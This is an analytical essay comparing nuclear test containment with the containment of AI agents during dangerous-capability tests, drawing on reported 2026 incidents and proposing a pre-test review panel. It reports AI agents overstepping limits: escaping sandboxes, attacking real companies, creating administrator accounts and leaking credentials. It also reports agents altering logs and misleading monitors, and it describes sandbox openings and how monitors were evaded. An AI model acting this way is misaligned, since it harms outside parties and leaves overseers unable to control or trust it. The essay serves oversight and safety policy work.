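Each barrier still fails only 5% of the time, so a tester who checked them one by one would notice no difference, but the whole system is now about 21 times as likely to fail. Separating the existing barriers would help more than adding a fourth that is open to the same common cause. The fourth barrier would only reduce the chance of failure from 1 in 380 to 1 in 400, while halving the beta factor would reduce it to about 1 in 730.

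Experience with nuclear reactors supports this. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has found that when one faulty component raises the chance of a common-cause failure, that increase is often a large part of the risk.

These beta factors describe equipment that breaks by accident. They may be much too low for barriers that a model is attacking, because the model can look for a weakness they share and then exploit it every time. In the worst case, every failure is shared, and three barriers are no better than one.

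### The same barriers, used thousands of times

The table applies these odds to 12 tests, about a year's worth in Nevada in the 1980s, and to the 141,006 runs that Anthropic searched in July.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that all three barriers fail | Expected failures in 12 tests | Expected failures in 141,006 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 8,000 | 0.0015 (one in about 670 years) | 18 |
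| 5% | 1 in 380 | 0.03 (one in about 32 years) | 370 |
| 20% | 1 in 99 | 0.12 (one in about 8 years) | 1,400 |
| All | 1 in 20 | 0.6 (one in about 20 months) | 7,050 |

Three independent barriers would have been ample for the 35-year Nevada programme, but the same barriers would be expected to fail 18 times in Anthropic's runs. A failure rate too low for a nuclear tester to see a failure in a lifetime can produce regular failures for an AI developer, because the developer does many more runs.

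Anthropic found six attacks in those runs. That is fewer than 18, but Anthropic relied largely on a single layer, so the lower number doesn't show that its barriers were better than three independent ones. An explosion pushes against every barrier in its way, but a model that can solve its task properly may never reach the limits of its sandbox, so the figure of 141,006 is a poor measure of how often that layer was tested.

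Some of the runs counted may also have had no internet connection, and Anthropic didn't give the period they covered, so the total is not a yearly figure. If models had gone beyond the test as often as they did at AISI, in ten of 122 runs, the same number of runs would have included about 11,600 such cases. The risk depends on how many runs give a model both a reason and a way to leave, and neither organisation has published that number.

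AI runs are also less independent of one another than nuclear tests. The ground differed from one nuclear test to the next, but a gap in a sandbox affects every run that uses it until someone closes the gap. Four of the six attacks came from the same exercise and hit the same company. An average of 18 failures could therefore mean none for a long time and then hundreds in a week.

### No largest possible model

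Nevada's engineers could design for the maximum credible yield. Their estimate could be wrong, as it was for Neptune, and other fields have made the same mistake. In September 2008, an electrical fault at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, released several tonnes of helium into its tunnel. According to *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026), the flow was well above the "maximum credible incident" in an earlier risk analysis. But a nuclear device contains only so much fuel and an accelerator only so much helium, so an engineer can at least try to calculate a limit.

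AI testers have no such calculation. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a successful test sets a lower bound on what a model can do. A model that breaks into a network can do at least that much, but one that fails might still succeed with better tools, more time or help from other agents.

In August 2026, OpenAI said that it could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached its "Critical" threshold for hacking. A model reaches that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI was still testing the model, so the tests had to go ahead before anyone knew how strong the sandbox needed to be. The threshold is also only a minimum, so a model that reaches it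 can be well above it.

AISI's simulated networks show that an apparent limit can disappear quickly. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", which simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

By December, two OpenAI models had solved AISI's cyber test Zero Energy in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 of its runs. The safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. A defended network might have taken longer to break into,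 but the models still found ways in that AISI had not put there.

GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack, never solved Zero Energy. A sandbox that could contain GPT-5.6 Sol might therefore not contain the models OpenAI tested a few months later.

A tester can also mistake the limit of a particular test for the limit of the model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation from September, found that the model could not break into fully hardened targets. Less than three months later, AISI reported that the same model had solved Zero Energy every time. The results are compatible because the targets were different, and Zero Energy may have been easier. But treating the September result as the model's maximum would have been a large risk. GPT-6 Astra also scored 100% on two of Irregular's sets of tasks, which doesn't show how much harder a task it could have completed.

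Forecasts of progress have changed quickly too. AISI estimates the length of hacking tasks that a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had lowered its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, and newer models then did better than projected, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

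Over the eight months from April to December, task length would double at the first rate and more than triple at the second. AI testers have no formula like the cube-root rule for burial depth to tell them how much stronger a sandbox must be when a model can complete longer tasks. Task length and the required strength may not even be closely related, since a model that can work on harder problems may need only one mistake in the network settings to escape.

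A model can surprise its testers by what it is willing to do as well as by what it can do. AISI said that its agents' actions in July were more severe than it had anticipated, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

### Radioactivity fades, but copies don't

The early testers' reliance on the wind was a bad policy, but it had some basis in physics. Xenon-133, a radioactive gas that fission produces, loses half its radioactivity about every five days, so less than a thousandth is left after two months. Some other fission products, such as caesium-137, last for decades, but wind and rain still spread them more thinly.

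Stolen data does not become less usable as it spreads. If someone passes a password to 1,000 people, each of them can use it as well as the first person could. On July 10, one of OpenAI's agents found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users and posted them on the agents' message board. Two days later, agents downloaded a private archive, encrypted it, split it into five parts and put them on a public page. Deleting such a page does not remove copies that other people have already made.

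Cancelling a stolen password helps only if its owner knows that the agents took it, and it does not recover private data.

The cleanup at OpenAI was therefore partly a search for what agents had left behind. In the first hours of July 20, staff disabled 311 software repositories that agents had used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and began rebuilding the compromised servers from scratch. In Nevada, a crew could follow a cloud with instruments and wait for the readings to fall, but OpenAI's staff had to find every account because a later agent could use any they missed to get back in.

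A nuclear device is destroyed in its test, but an AI model can also carry learned behavior from one test to the next. OpenAI's research model had learned in training to improvise ways of communicating, and that habit could have passed to any model developed from it. By July 25, OpenAI had stopped training and running both the research model and its derivatives.

### Records that a model can influence

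An AI model's output can mislead the system monitoring it, whereas gas cannot mislead a radiation detector, even though the detector can break or go off the scale. In 2026, models' output misled one of Anthropic's monitors and falsified some records at OpenAI. OpenAI says that no tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. But METR found altered entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined and could not rule out more.

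A tester therefore needs at least one source of evidence that the model cannot write to, such as a count of network traffic kept on a separate machine.

### Was it the sandbox or the model?

When a nuclear test leaked, investigators asked how the ground had behaved and what people had overlooked, and no one held the gas responsible. After the AI incidents, people disagreed about how much of the blame belonged to the model, and Anthropic changed its own position within about six weeks.

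In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to "a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and its task. Anthropic thought the models had arguably been reasonable to take the internet for part of the simulation, because the prompts had told them they were offline and realistic targets are normal in hacking exercises. Anthropic was also encouraged that its most recent model had stopped after recognising a real company.

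In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have based such strong claims about the models' beliefs on what they wrote. It now described the faults in their behaviour as biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a tendency to keep working on the task even when this could cause harm.

The new view rested largely on replays, in which researchers changed the text of an incident's record at one point and let the model continue from there many times. If a false belief had caused the attack, correcting the belief should have prevented it.

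Evidence that the internet was real did little to stop Mythos 5 from publishing the malicious software. When researchers added such evidence just before the model committed itself to publishing, the share of replays in which it acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in about 45% of them, much as before. It stopped using that route only when told outright that the server was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated place to publish the software in 22% of replays.

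The researchers also paused the record at different points and asked Mythos 5 whether it might be affecting real systems. Soon after it decided to publish the software, it acknowledged that it might be in as many as 88% of its answers. Fewer than 200 actions later, it did so in only about 15%, even though the evidence that the internet was real had been growing. This suggests that the belief in a simulation was partly a result of the decision and not its cause. But Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm about twice as often when the researchers told it that the answer was private, so its statements about its own beliefs are weak evidence either way.

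Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it had permission to attack. Adding a record showing that the company had existed for years hardly changed the model's behaviour, and it still interacted with the company's systems in about two-thirds of replays. When researchers added a notice forbidding access, the share fell to 23%, and nearly all of those interactions involved only reading. With an explicit note from the operator, the share fell to zero.

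The replays also weakened the most encouraging evidence from July. When researchers restarted the unreleased research model from the point where it had originally stopped, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. It might have stopped later in the others, but the good outcome in the real incident was at least partly luck. The model did much better when researchers told it that it could end a broken task without a penalty. It then quit within four turns of losing its original target every time.

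In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. These actions included faking an identity, planting malicious code, deceiving a person and breaking into an outsider's system.

These percentages probably overstate the danger, since a model that attacks something it correctly believes is a simulation may not attack a real company. In about a quarter of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it thought the computers were real but the people were bots or actors. But in the original incident, Mythos 5 had wrongly called the internet a simulation.

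Anthropic's newer models did better, but that may not be true of new models in general. AISI reported on September 28 that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. (In a supply-chain attack, the attacker plants harmful code in software that other people will install.)

A choice Anthropic made before releasing Mythos 5 also supports the September view. It trained two versions, one of which had practised on tasks with a real obstacle, where it earned a reward only for accepting failure. Anthropic released the other, partly because its staff found it more usable, and now considers this a mistake. In a later comparison, a version with more training on such tasks scored about 2.8 for biased reasoning, against about 4.1 for the released model, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10.

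The September account is the more convincing of the two. It draws on experiments as well as the models' own explanations, and Anthropic had little to gain from concluding that its product was at fault. But the researchers used other AI models to classify most of the results. Each replay also started from a record in which the model had already made much progress toward an attack, which may have made it more likely to continue.

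But Anthropic never withdrew its claim that a closed connection would have prevented all of the attacks. The attacks required both the open connection and the models' behaviour, so the dispute is partly about which to fix first. In a dangerous-capability test, testers have to fix the connection first, because they can't rely on a model they don't yet understand to behave well.

### Things that nobody could do in Nevada

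Testers can also improve the model's behaviour, which gives them a kind of protection that nuclear engineers never had. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems were within the exercise, it stopped at once in 90% of replays. If it had taken three turns since the reminder, it stopped in only 40%. A single instruction at the start of a run lasting many hours may therefore have much less effect than a fresh reminder, and testers may need to repeat it.

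AI testers can also stop a test after it has started, whereas a nuclear test crew could only watch once the device had gone off. Mythos 5 reached the real internet at about its 30th action but did not publish working malicious software until about its 1,400th, so a monitor could have ended the run at any of the more than 1,300 actions in between.

Opus 4.7 gave much less warning. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, it began downloading users' email addresses about 25 actions after it found the real company. An automatic monitor could still have acted in time, but a person reviewing the transcript the next day would have been too late. Anthropic says its new monitors, which halt a run when a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet, reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. But it tested them on cases it already knew about, so they may work less well on new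 behaviour, and halting a run doesn't undo what the model has already sent.

A sandbox is easier to inspect than the ground around a nuclear test. Geologists had to infer the state of the ground from a few samples, whereas a tester can in principle read every setting and try every connection. The tester can also replace a faulty sandbox with a copy that is identical except for the repair. Testers can therefore learn a good deal about the new sandbox from a rehearsal in the old one, as long as nobody changes the settings or brings in a more capable model. A nuclear crew could move to another hole, but the rock there would be different.

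AI testers can repeat an accident, which is perhaps their greatest advantage over nuclear testers. Experts never agreed on exactly why Baneberry vented or what broke the doors at Mighty Oak, partly because each accident happened only once and the explosion destroyed much of the evidence. Anthropic's researchers could return to the moment before an attack, change one sentence, and rerun it dozens of times to see what happened.

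METR estimated that its investigation at OpenAI used about $400,000 worth of computing credits in six days. That is little more than 1% of the value of the equipment lost at Mighty Oak. The greater difficulty is that a replay cannot safely include the real internet. In the longer replays, another AI model had to make up the replies from outside systems, and a model that detects this may act differently than it would in a real test.

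## Could a review panel like the nuclear one work for AI tests?

A review panel could work for the riskiest AI tests if it reviewed each type of test once rather than every run, and if its approval lapsed whenever the model or the sandbox changed. After the 2026 incidents, AI organisations added much of what such a panel would check to their own rules, but none has described a step in which outsiders examine the whole design before a test begins.

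### The rules AI testers wrote after the incidents

Anthropic set conditions for outside testers in August, such as an offline sandbox and a live monitor. It also advised them to phrase limits in the prompt as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a claim that the model has no access can turn out to be false. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the tester first work out whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of scope. In Anthropic's own tests, an automatic filter now blocks an attempt to break out before the computer executes it, then ends the task and alerts a person.

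OpenAI is rebuilding its research network on the assumption that an agent may take over any single machine or service. High-risk runs must take place in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls, one around the sandbox and one around the whole computing cluster. These runs are not allowed any path to the internet, even through another service, although some can use saved web pages. OpenAI is also adding decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them, and building a tool that can halt every run of a given type at once.

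When its agents went beyond their test, AISI already had guidelines for choosing a sandbox. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* grades isolation separately for the tools a model can use, the host machine and the network. On those scales, the July test was well isolated from the host machine but wide open on the network. The senior person responsible for the test and the technical lead make each choice, so the guidelines work only if those people notice that models have improved.

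Software can enforce some of these choices. In METR's tests, every sandbox starts without internet access. METR's *Isolation Levels*, a manual for the people who run the tests, describes a "strict" level at which a sandbox can reach only the addresses listed by whoever launches the test. The task's own settings cannot expand that access, and the software won't start a run if any of the strict controls is missing. But strict is the default only where the operator has chosen it. At the standard level, each task's author decides what the sandbox can reach.

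METR also investigates other organisations' incidents. Anthropic's agreement with METR covers transcripts from outside the period of the attacks and lets Anthropic's staff share confidential information. AISI was still settling the scope of its own review by METR when it published its August report. METR's *Updates*, which lists its publications up to November 5, includes no findings on either organisation's incidents.

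Some of METR's work is closer to a review in advance. In March, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring of AI agents, and in October an employee of METR and one of Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new weaknesses, but they examined a company's general monitoring rather than the design of a particular test.

The table compares the nuclear review with what AI organisations have made public.

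| What the nuclear review did | Nearest equivalent in AI testing |
|---|---|
| Favoured designs that had worked before | Written rules at Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI |
| Confirmed that the crew had built the design as planned | Anthropic's check before each evaluation; METR's strict level |
| Had a standing group from several institutions judge each design | None |
| Recorded each expert's confidence before the test | None |
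| Kept cost and schedule out of the judgment | None |
| Kept a permanent record of every review | Reports on tests that went wrong |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of safety leaders, has part of this role. It assesses what models can do and whether the safeguards are adequate, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety. Neither is a panel of outsiders reviewing each design. The nuclear panel also brought rival laboratories together, and *Containing Underground Nuclear Explosions* credits its debates with improving containment methods in general. AI developers mostly learn about one another's sandboxes from reports on how the sandboxes failed.

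### A panel file for one hacking test

This proposal adapts the nuclear procedure, and no AI organisation uses it. Suppose a developer wants to test an unreleased model on 200 hacking tasks, five times each, with up to 24 hours per run. The agents need ordinary software packages. The developer submits one file covering all 1,000 runs.

The file for reviewers begins with a description of the test environment. The developer can export every setting directly from the machines and give reviewers all of them, which avoids the selective presentations that troubled some members of the nuclear panel. Reviewers also need the exact prompt, the model version and a list of tasks that nobody has solved. If that list has 40 tasks, reviewers should expect some agents to look for a way to score without solving them, and should check that an agent can give up without a penalty.

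The next item is the worst credible capability, which corresponds to a nuclear device's maximum credible yield. Nobody can calculate this for a model, so the developer has to assume a level of attack. A reasonable assumption is that an agent takes full control of its own container, finds an unknown flaw in a service it can reach, and knows whatever earlier agents learned. OpenAI's agents did all of this in July, so the assumption is a minimum for a newer model.

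The developer then lists every opening in the sandbox, including those that seem harmless. METR's manual warns that it is easy to miss web search and similar tools that some AI providers run on their own machines, where the sandbox's network rules have no effect. A model can use these tools to reach the internet even if its sandbox has no internet connection.

| Opening | Why the test needs it | Danger | Change before approval |
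|---|---|---|---|
| Connection to the model | The model runs outside the sandbox | Web search and other tools on the provider's machines | Switch those tools off |
| Software packages | The tasks use them | Agents fetch outside pages or leave messages | Supply a fixed, read-only copy on an offline machine |
| Graphics processors | Some tasks need the computing power | The container loses one layer of separation from its host | Run these tasks on machines used for nothing else |
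| Results and logs | Testers need the data | Agents alter the entries | Keep a second record that agents cannot write to |

The entry on graphics processors also comes from METR's manual. The manual's strictest runtimes cannot use these chips, so a tester who needs them has to accept an ordinary container for that part of the test.

Four barriers remain: the virtual machine, the network rules around the sandbox, a firewall around the cluster and a live monitor. The file lists who can change each one and what could defeat it. If one administrator's account controls both the virtual machine and the sandbox's network rules, the panel would count them as one barrier until the developer put them under separate accounts. If the monitor reads the model's reasoning, the developer could add a simple counter that raises an alarm at any outside traffic, whatever the model has written.

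The leak check has two parts. Before the panel meets, the developer runs the escape rehearsal that Anthropic requires of outside testers. The model starts by studying the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses, and has instructions to stop and report if it gets out. On the day of the test, a script inside the sandbox tries to load a web page, look up an outside address and make the package machine fetch something, and every attempt has to fail. The script takes minutes and should run again before each new batch.

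Each reviewer then gives a rating on the nuclear scale, from A (high confidence) to C (some doubt), and states which parts of the file they examined. AI reviewers would also estimate the chance that at least one of the 1,000 runs escapes containment, although members of the nuclear panel never put a number on their confidence. If the runs are independent, an estimate of 1% implies a chance of about one in 100,000 for each run.

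Numerical risk estimates would also let other people check the panel's judgment. If it approved 50 files in a year, each with an estimated 1% risk of failure, and those estimates were right, three or more failures would happen only about once in 70 years, so that many would be strong evidence of overconfidence. A year without failures would be much weaker evidence of good judgment, because 50 successes are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a risk of nearly 6% per file.

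The reviewers would give ratings instead of voting. A single C rating would send the file back to the developer, and a named executive outside the test team would make the final decision with every rating attached.

The stop rule has to be settled before anyone is under pressure to finish the test. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts, staff running a hacking test can still dismiss an accurate alert as normal activity, so the file should list events that end the test automatically. These could include traffic to an outside address, a message between two runs, a scan of machines that aren't targets or the loss of the monitor. Staff on duty could stop a run for other reasons, but they could not waive anything on the list, and a restart would need the panel's agreement. Some harmless runs would end early, which would waste computing time but hurt nobody outside.

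Finally, a body other than the developer records each test's settings, its ratings and the reasons for them, and its outcome, on a system that no tested model can reach. The records have to include successful tests, because otherwise nobody can find out whether tests with lower ratings were more likely to leak.

A file like this would have made AISI's weakness in July hard to overlook. It would have listed the whole internet as an opening and the models' safety training as the only barrier there. OpenAI's file would have shown one package service connected to every sandbox, though the reviewers would still have had to ask whether an agent could use it to reach outside. But the proposal benefits from hindsight, and the next failure may come through something that nobody thinks to list.

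### Could a panel keep up?

The nuclear panel met about nine times a year. An AI panel could not review thousands of runs one by one, so it would have to review classes of evaluation instead. Runs belong to the same class if they use the same sandbox, openings and stop rule, and if the model is no more capable than the level assumed in the file. With 50 classes a year, the panel would review about one file a week. But a single oversight would affect every run in the class, so a class with thousands of runs should get a longer rehearsal than one with ten.

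Even a list of test classes can grow too long for a panel to review. In spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious environments for human review, but some reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. A panel should therefore review only the classes in which testers have removed safeguards or given a model live internet access. Automatic checks would have to cover the rest.

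Delay is a more serious problem, because developers use these tests to learn what safeguards a model needs. The nuclear laboratories presented their plans up to three months ahead. At the doubling time AISI estimated in February, the length of hacking tasks that models can complete would grow by more than half in three months. A review that took that long could hold up useful safety work and be out of date by the time the test began.

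The panel could avoid most of that delay by reviewing the sandbox before the model is ready. Reviewers would then only have to confirm that the settings still match and that the new model doesn't exceed the capability in the file. But even reviews planned to be short tend to run over. METR planned to spend two days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. It went back twice, partly because the first data were incomplete, and finished 18 days after it started.

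Approval should lapse when the developer trains the model further, gives it more time to reason, adds a tool or changes a network setting. It should also lapse after a fixed period, perhaps three months, in case nobody thought to report a change. AISI's decision to allow internet access had no expiry date. Software like METR's could enforce part of the rule by comparing the settings with the approved file and blocking the run if they differ. People would still have to judge, on incomplete evidence, whether a new model was too capable for the old sandbox.

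A panel with too few staff would create a backlog or approve files without reading them properly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a proposal to have the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) check models before release. The requirement would be effective only if the agency had the people and tools to keep pace with every release.

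### Could anyone trust its judgment?

Few people outside the AI industry know these sandboxes well enough to review them, so a panel would probably draw some members from the developers. Including engineers from competing developers could recreate the rivalry that helped keep the nuclear panel's reviews serious. The panel would also need someone who secures ordinary computer networks for a living, since the package service and the open connection were both network problems.

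METR's investigation at OpenAI shows how much the terms of a review matter. OpenAI had the right to remove confidential details, chose which dates METR could examine, and limited it to 30 direct quotations from the models' reasoning. The review did not cover OpenAI's plans to fix the problem. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments.

METR also admitted it worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of its decisions about wording and redaction. It stands by its conclusions. Reviewers would have less reason to worry about this if review were compulsory, as it was in Nevada, because a developer could not respond to criticism by keeping them out.

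Wider access can help reviewers look for what a presenter has left out. In October, Anthropic gave METR's researchers the same level of access to its internal systems as employees have, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*. Reviewers still depend on the developer's goodwill if the developer can withdraw that access later.

A government panel would depend less on goodwill. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, with only about five leading developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. But AISI's own test went wrong, even though it is a government institute with expert staff. Government testers would also need to submit files to reviewers who hadn't designed the test.

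Secrecy is a good reason for caution, because a complete panel file would show an attacker how a developer's network fits together, and reviewers are targets themselves. METR disclosed that in March thieves took a key that let them run public AI models at METR's expense. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to get internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information.

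Reviewers could read the full file on the developer's premises, as METR's staff did at OpenAI. The panel could then publish the ratings, the number of runs and the outcome, but not the network details. The model under test must not see the file either. METR already takes a similar precaution on a small scale. When its software blocks a forbidden tool, the error message doesn't name the setting that would allow it, because the model may read the message.

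The nuclear record most strongly supports the worry about false assurance, since all four official leaks followed high ratings. An A from an AI panel could make a developer less careful, especially after a run of successes. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that developers can no longer guarantee agents will stay inside their tests, and that researchers don't expect better security alone to prevent a repeat.

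An AI panel can protect itself from this better than the nuclear one could, by hiring someone to attack the design before it gives a rating. METR found new weaknesses in each company's monitoring in only three weeks, which suggests that a panel that only read documents would miss a lot. The attacker should get credit for finding a way out and should not work for the team that built the sandbox. A failed attack would not prove that the next model would also fail to get out.

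### Testing offline, or not at all

The panel's easiest recommendation would often be to run the test offline. This may underestimate what a model can do, but for many tasks, a fixed set of software packages and a store of saved web pages would make up much of the difference. The tester can then report the result as a minimum for the model's capability, which is all any capability test provides. Testing offline also makes a model that mistakes the real internet for a simulation much less dangerous, because it can reach only a simulated one.

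Live internet access is easier to justify when a test is about the live internet, such as whether a model can find and use a newly published flaw. Even then, a filter could let the model read approved pages and block anything else it tries to send. A test that requires a model to contact strangers or write to public websites should need a much stronger justification.

Some tests aren't worth running because the developer would take the same precautions whatever the result. Suppose a developer already treats a model as able to break into well-defended networks and has restricted it accordingly. A harder hacking test might be scientifically interesting, but a 1% chance of an attack on outsiders would be a large risk to take for that. Nuclear officials made similar choices when they gave up cratering tests after Schooner and stopped using Frenchman Flat after Diagonal Line.

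The panel shouldn't make that choice itself. As in Nevada, it would judge only the risk of a leak, and the executive would have to explain in writing what decision the test would inform.

However, cancelling a test does not make a model safe. If the developer releases the model or lets staff use it with internet access, the same behaviour can appear where nobody is looking for it. The false tip to the Philadelphia police, for example, came from fairly routine work. Cancelling a test therefore makes sense only if the developer also restricts the model as though it had failed the test. That is expensive for a company whose rivals do not do the same. Anthropic says it supports a coordinated, verifiable way of pacing AI development partly because models are difficult to test reliably.

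### What the law requires

The main American laws and bills cover what a developer publishes, what it reports after an incident, or whether it may release a model. California, New York and Illinois have laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). But a containment failure can happen during testing, before any release. Incident reports could give a panel useful cases to study, but only after such a failure has happened.

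In Massachusetts, the state Senate passed a provision in July that would require independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. The House version of the bill omits it, and negotiators from the two chambers had not agreed by early December. The provision dies unless both chambers pass a common text by January 5 (Mendelsohn 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). Such a law would bring in independent testers, who would also need to contain the models.

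At the federal level, the draft SAFE AI Act comes closest to allowing a review before a test. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). These evaluators could examine a sandbox before a run if they had the right to see the plans and to object. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would give executives a financial reason to take a C seriously.

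The SAFE AI Act is still far from taking effect. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on November 19 and were still asking experts to comment on the text, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Jacobs cited models that "break out of test environments" as a reason for the bill. By December 4 the bill was a discussion draft, and most of its measures would start only 18 months after it became law.

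Two other bills would help less with containment. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues regard as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. This requirement could lead to more dangerous tests, since developers would need results to show the regulator. The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive of the three. Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte had earlier proposed independent audits of large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Congress has passed none of these bills.

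The White House may act sooner. Its task force on advanced AI, the SI Force, has given the leading developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. If those auditors examine test designs as well as finished models, they could do much of a panel's work without a new law. But auditors hired by developers would be less independent than a panel, and if five developers each hired a different auditor, they would have no shared record to learn from.

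In Europe, lawyers disagree about whether existing law covers dangerous capability tests. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The Next Web reported in October 2026, in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*, that some lawyers think the research exemption puts capability tests outside the Act.

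Their argument is strongest for the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. It is weaker for models already on sale. A regulator might also reply that the test became a real-world test when the model broke into a real company. A tester who meant to keep the model in a sealed sandbox could answer that nobody had chosen to test it in the real world. The European Commission may soon have to take a position. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month.
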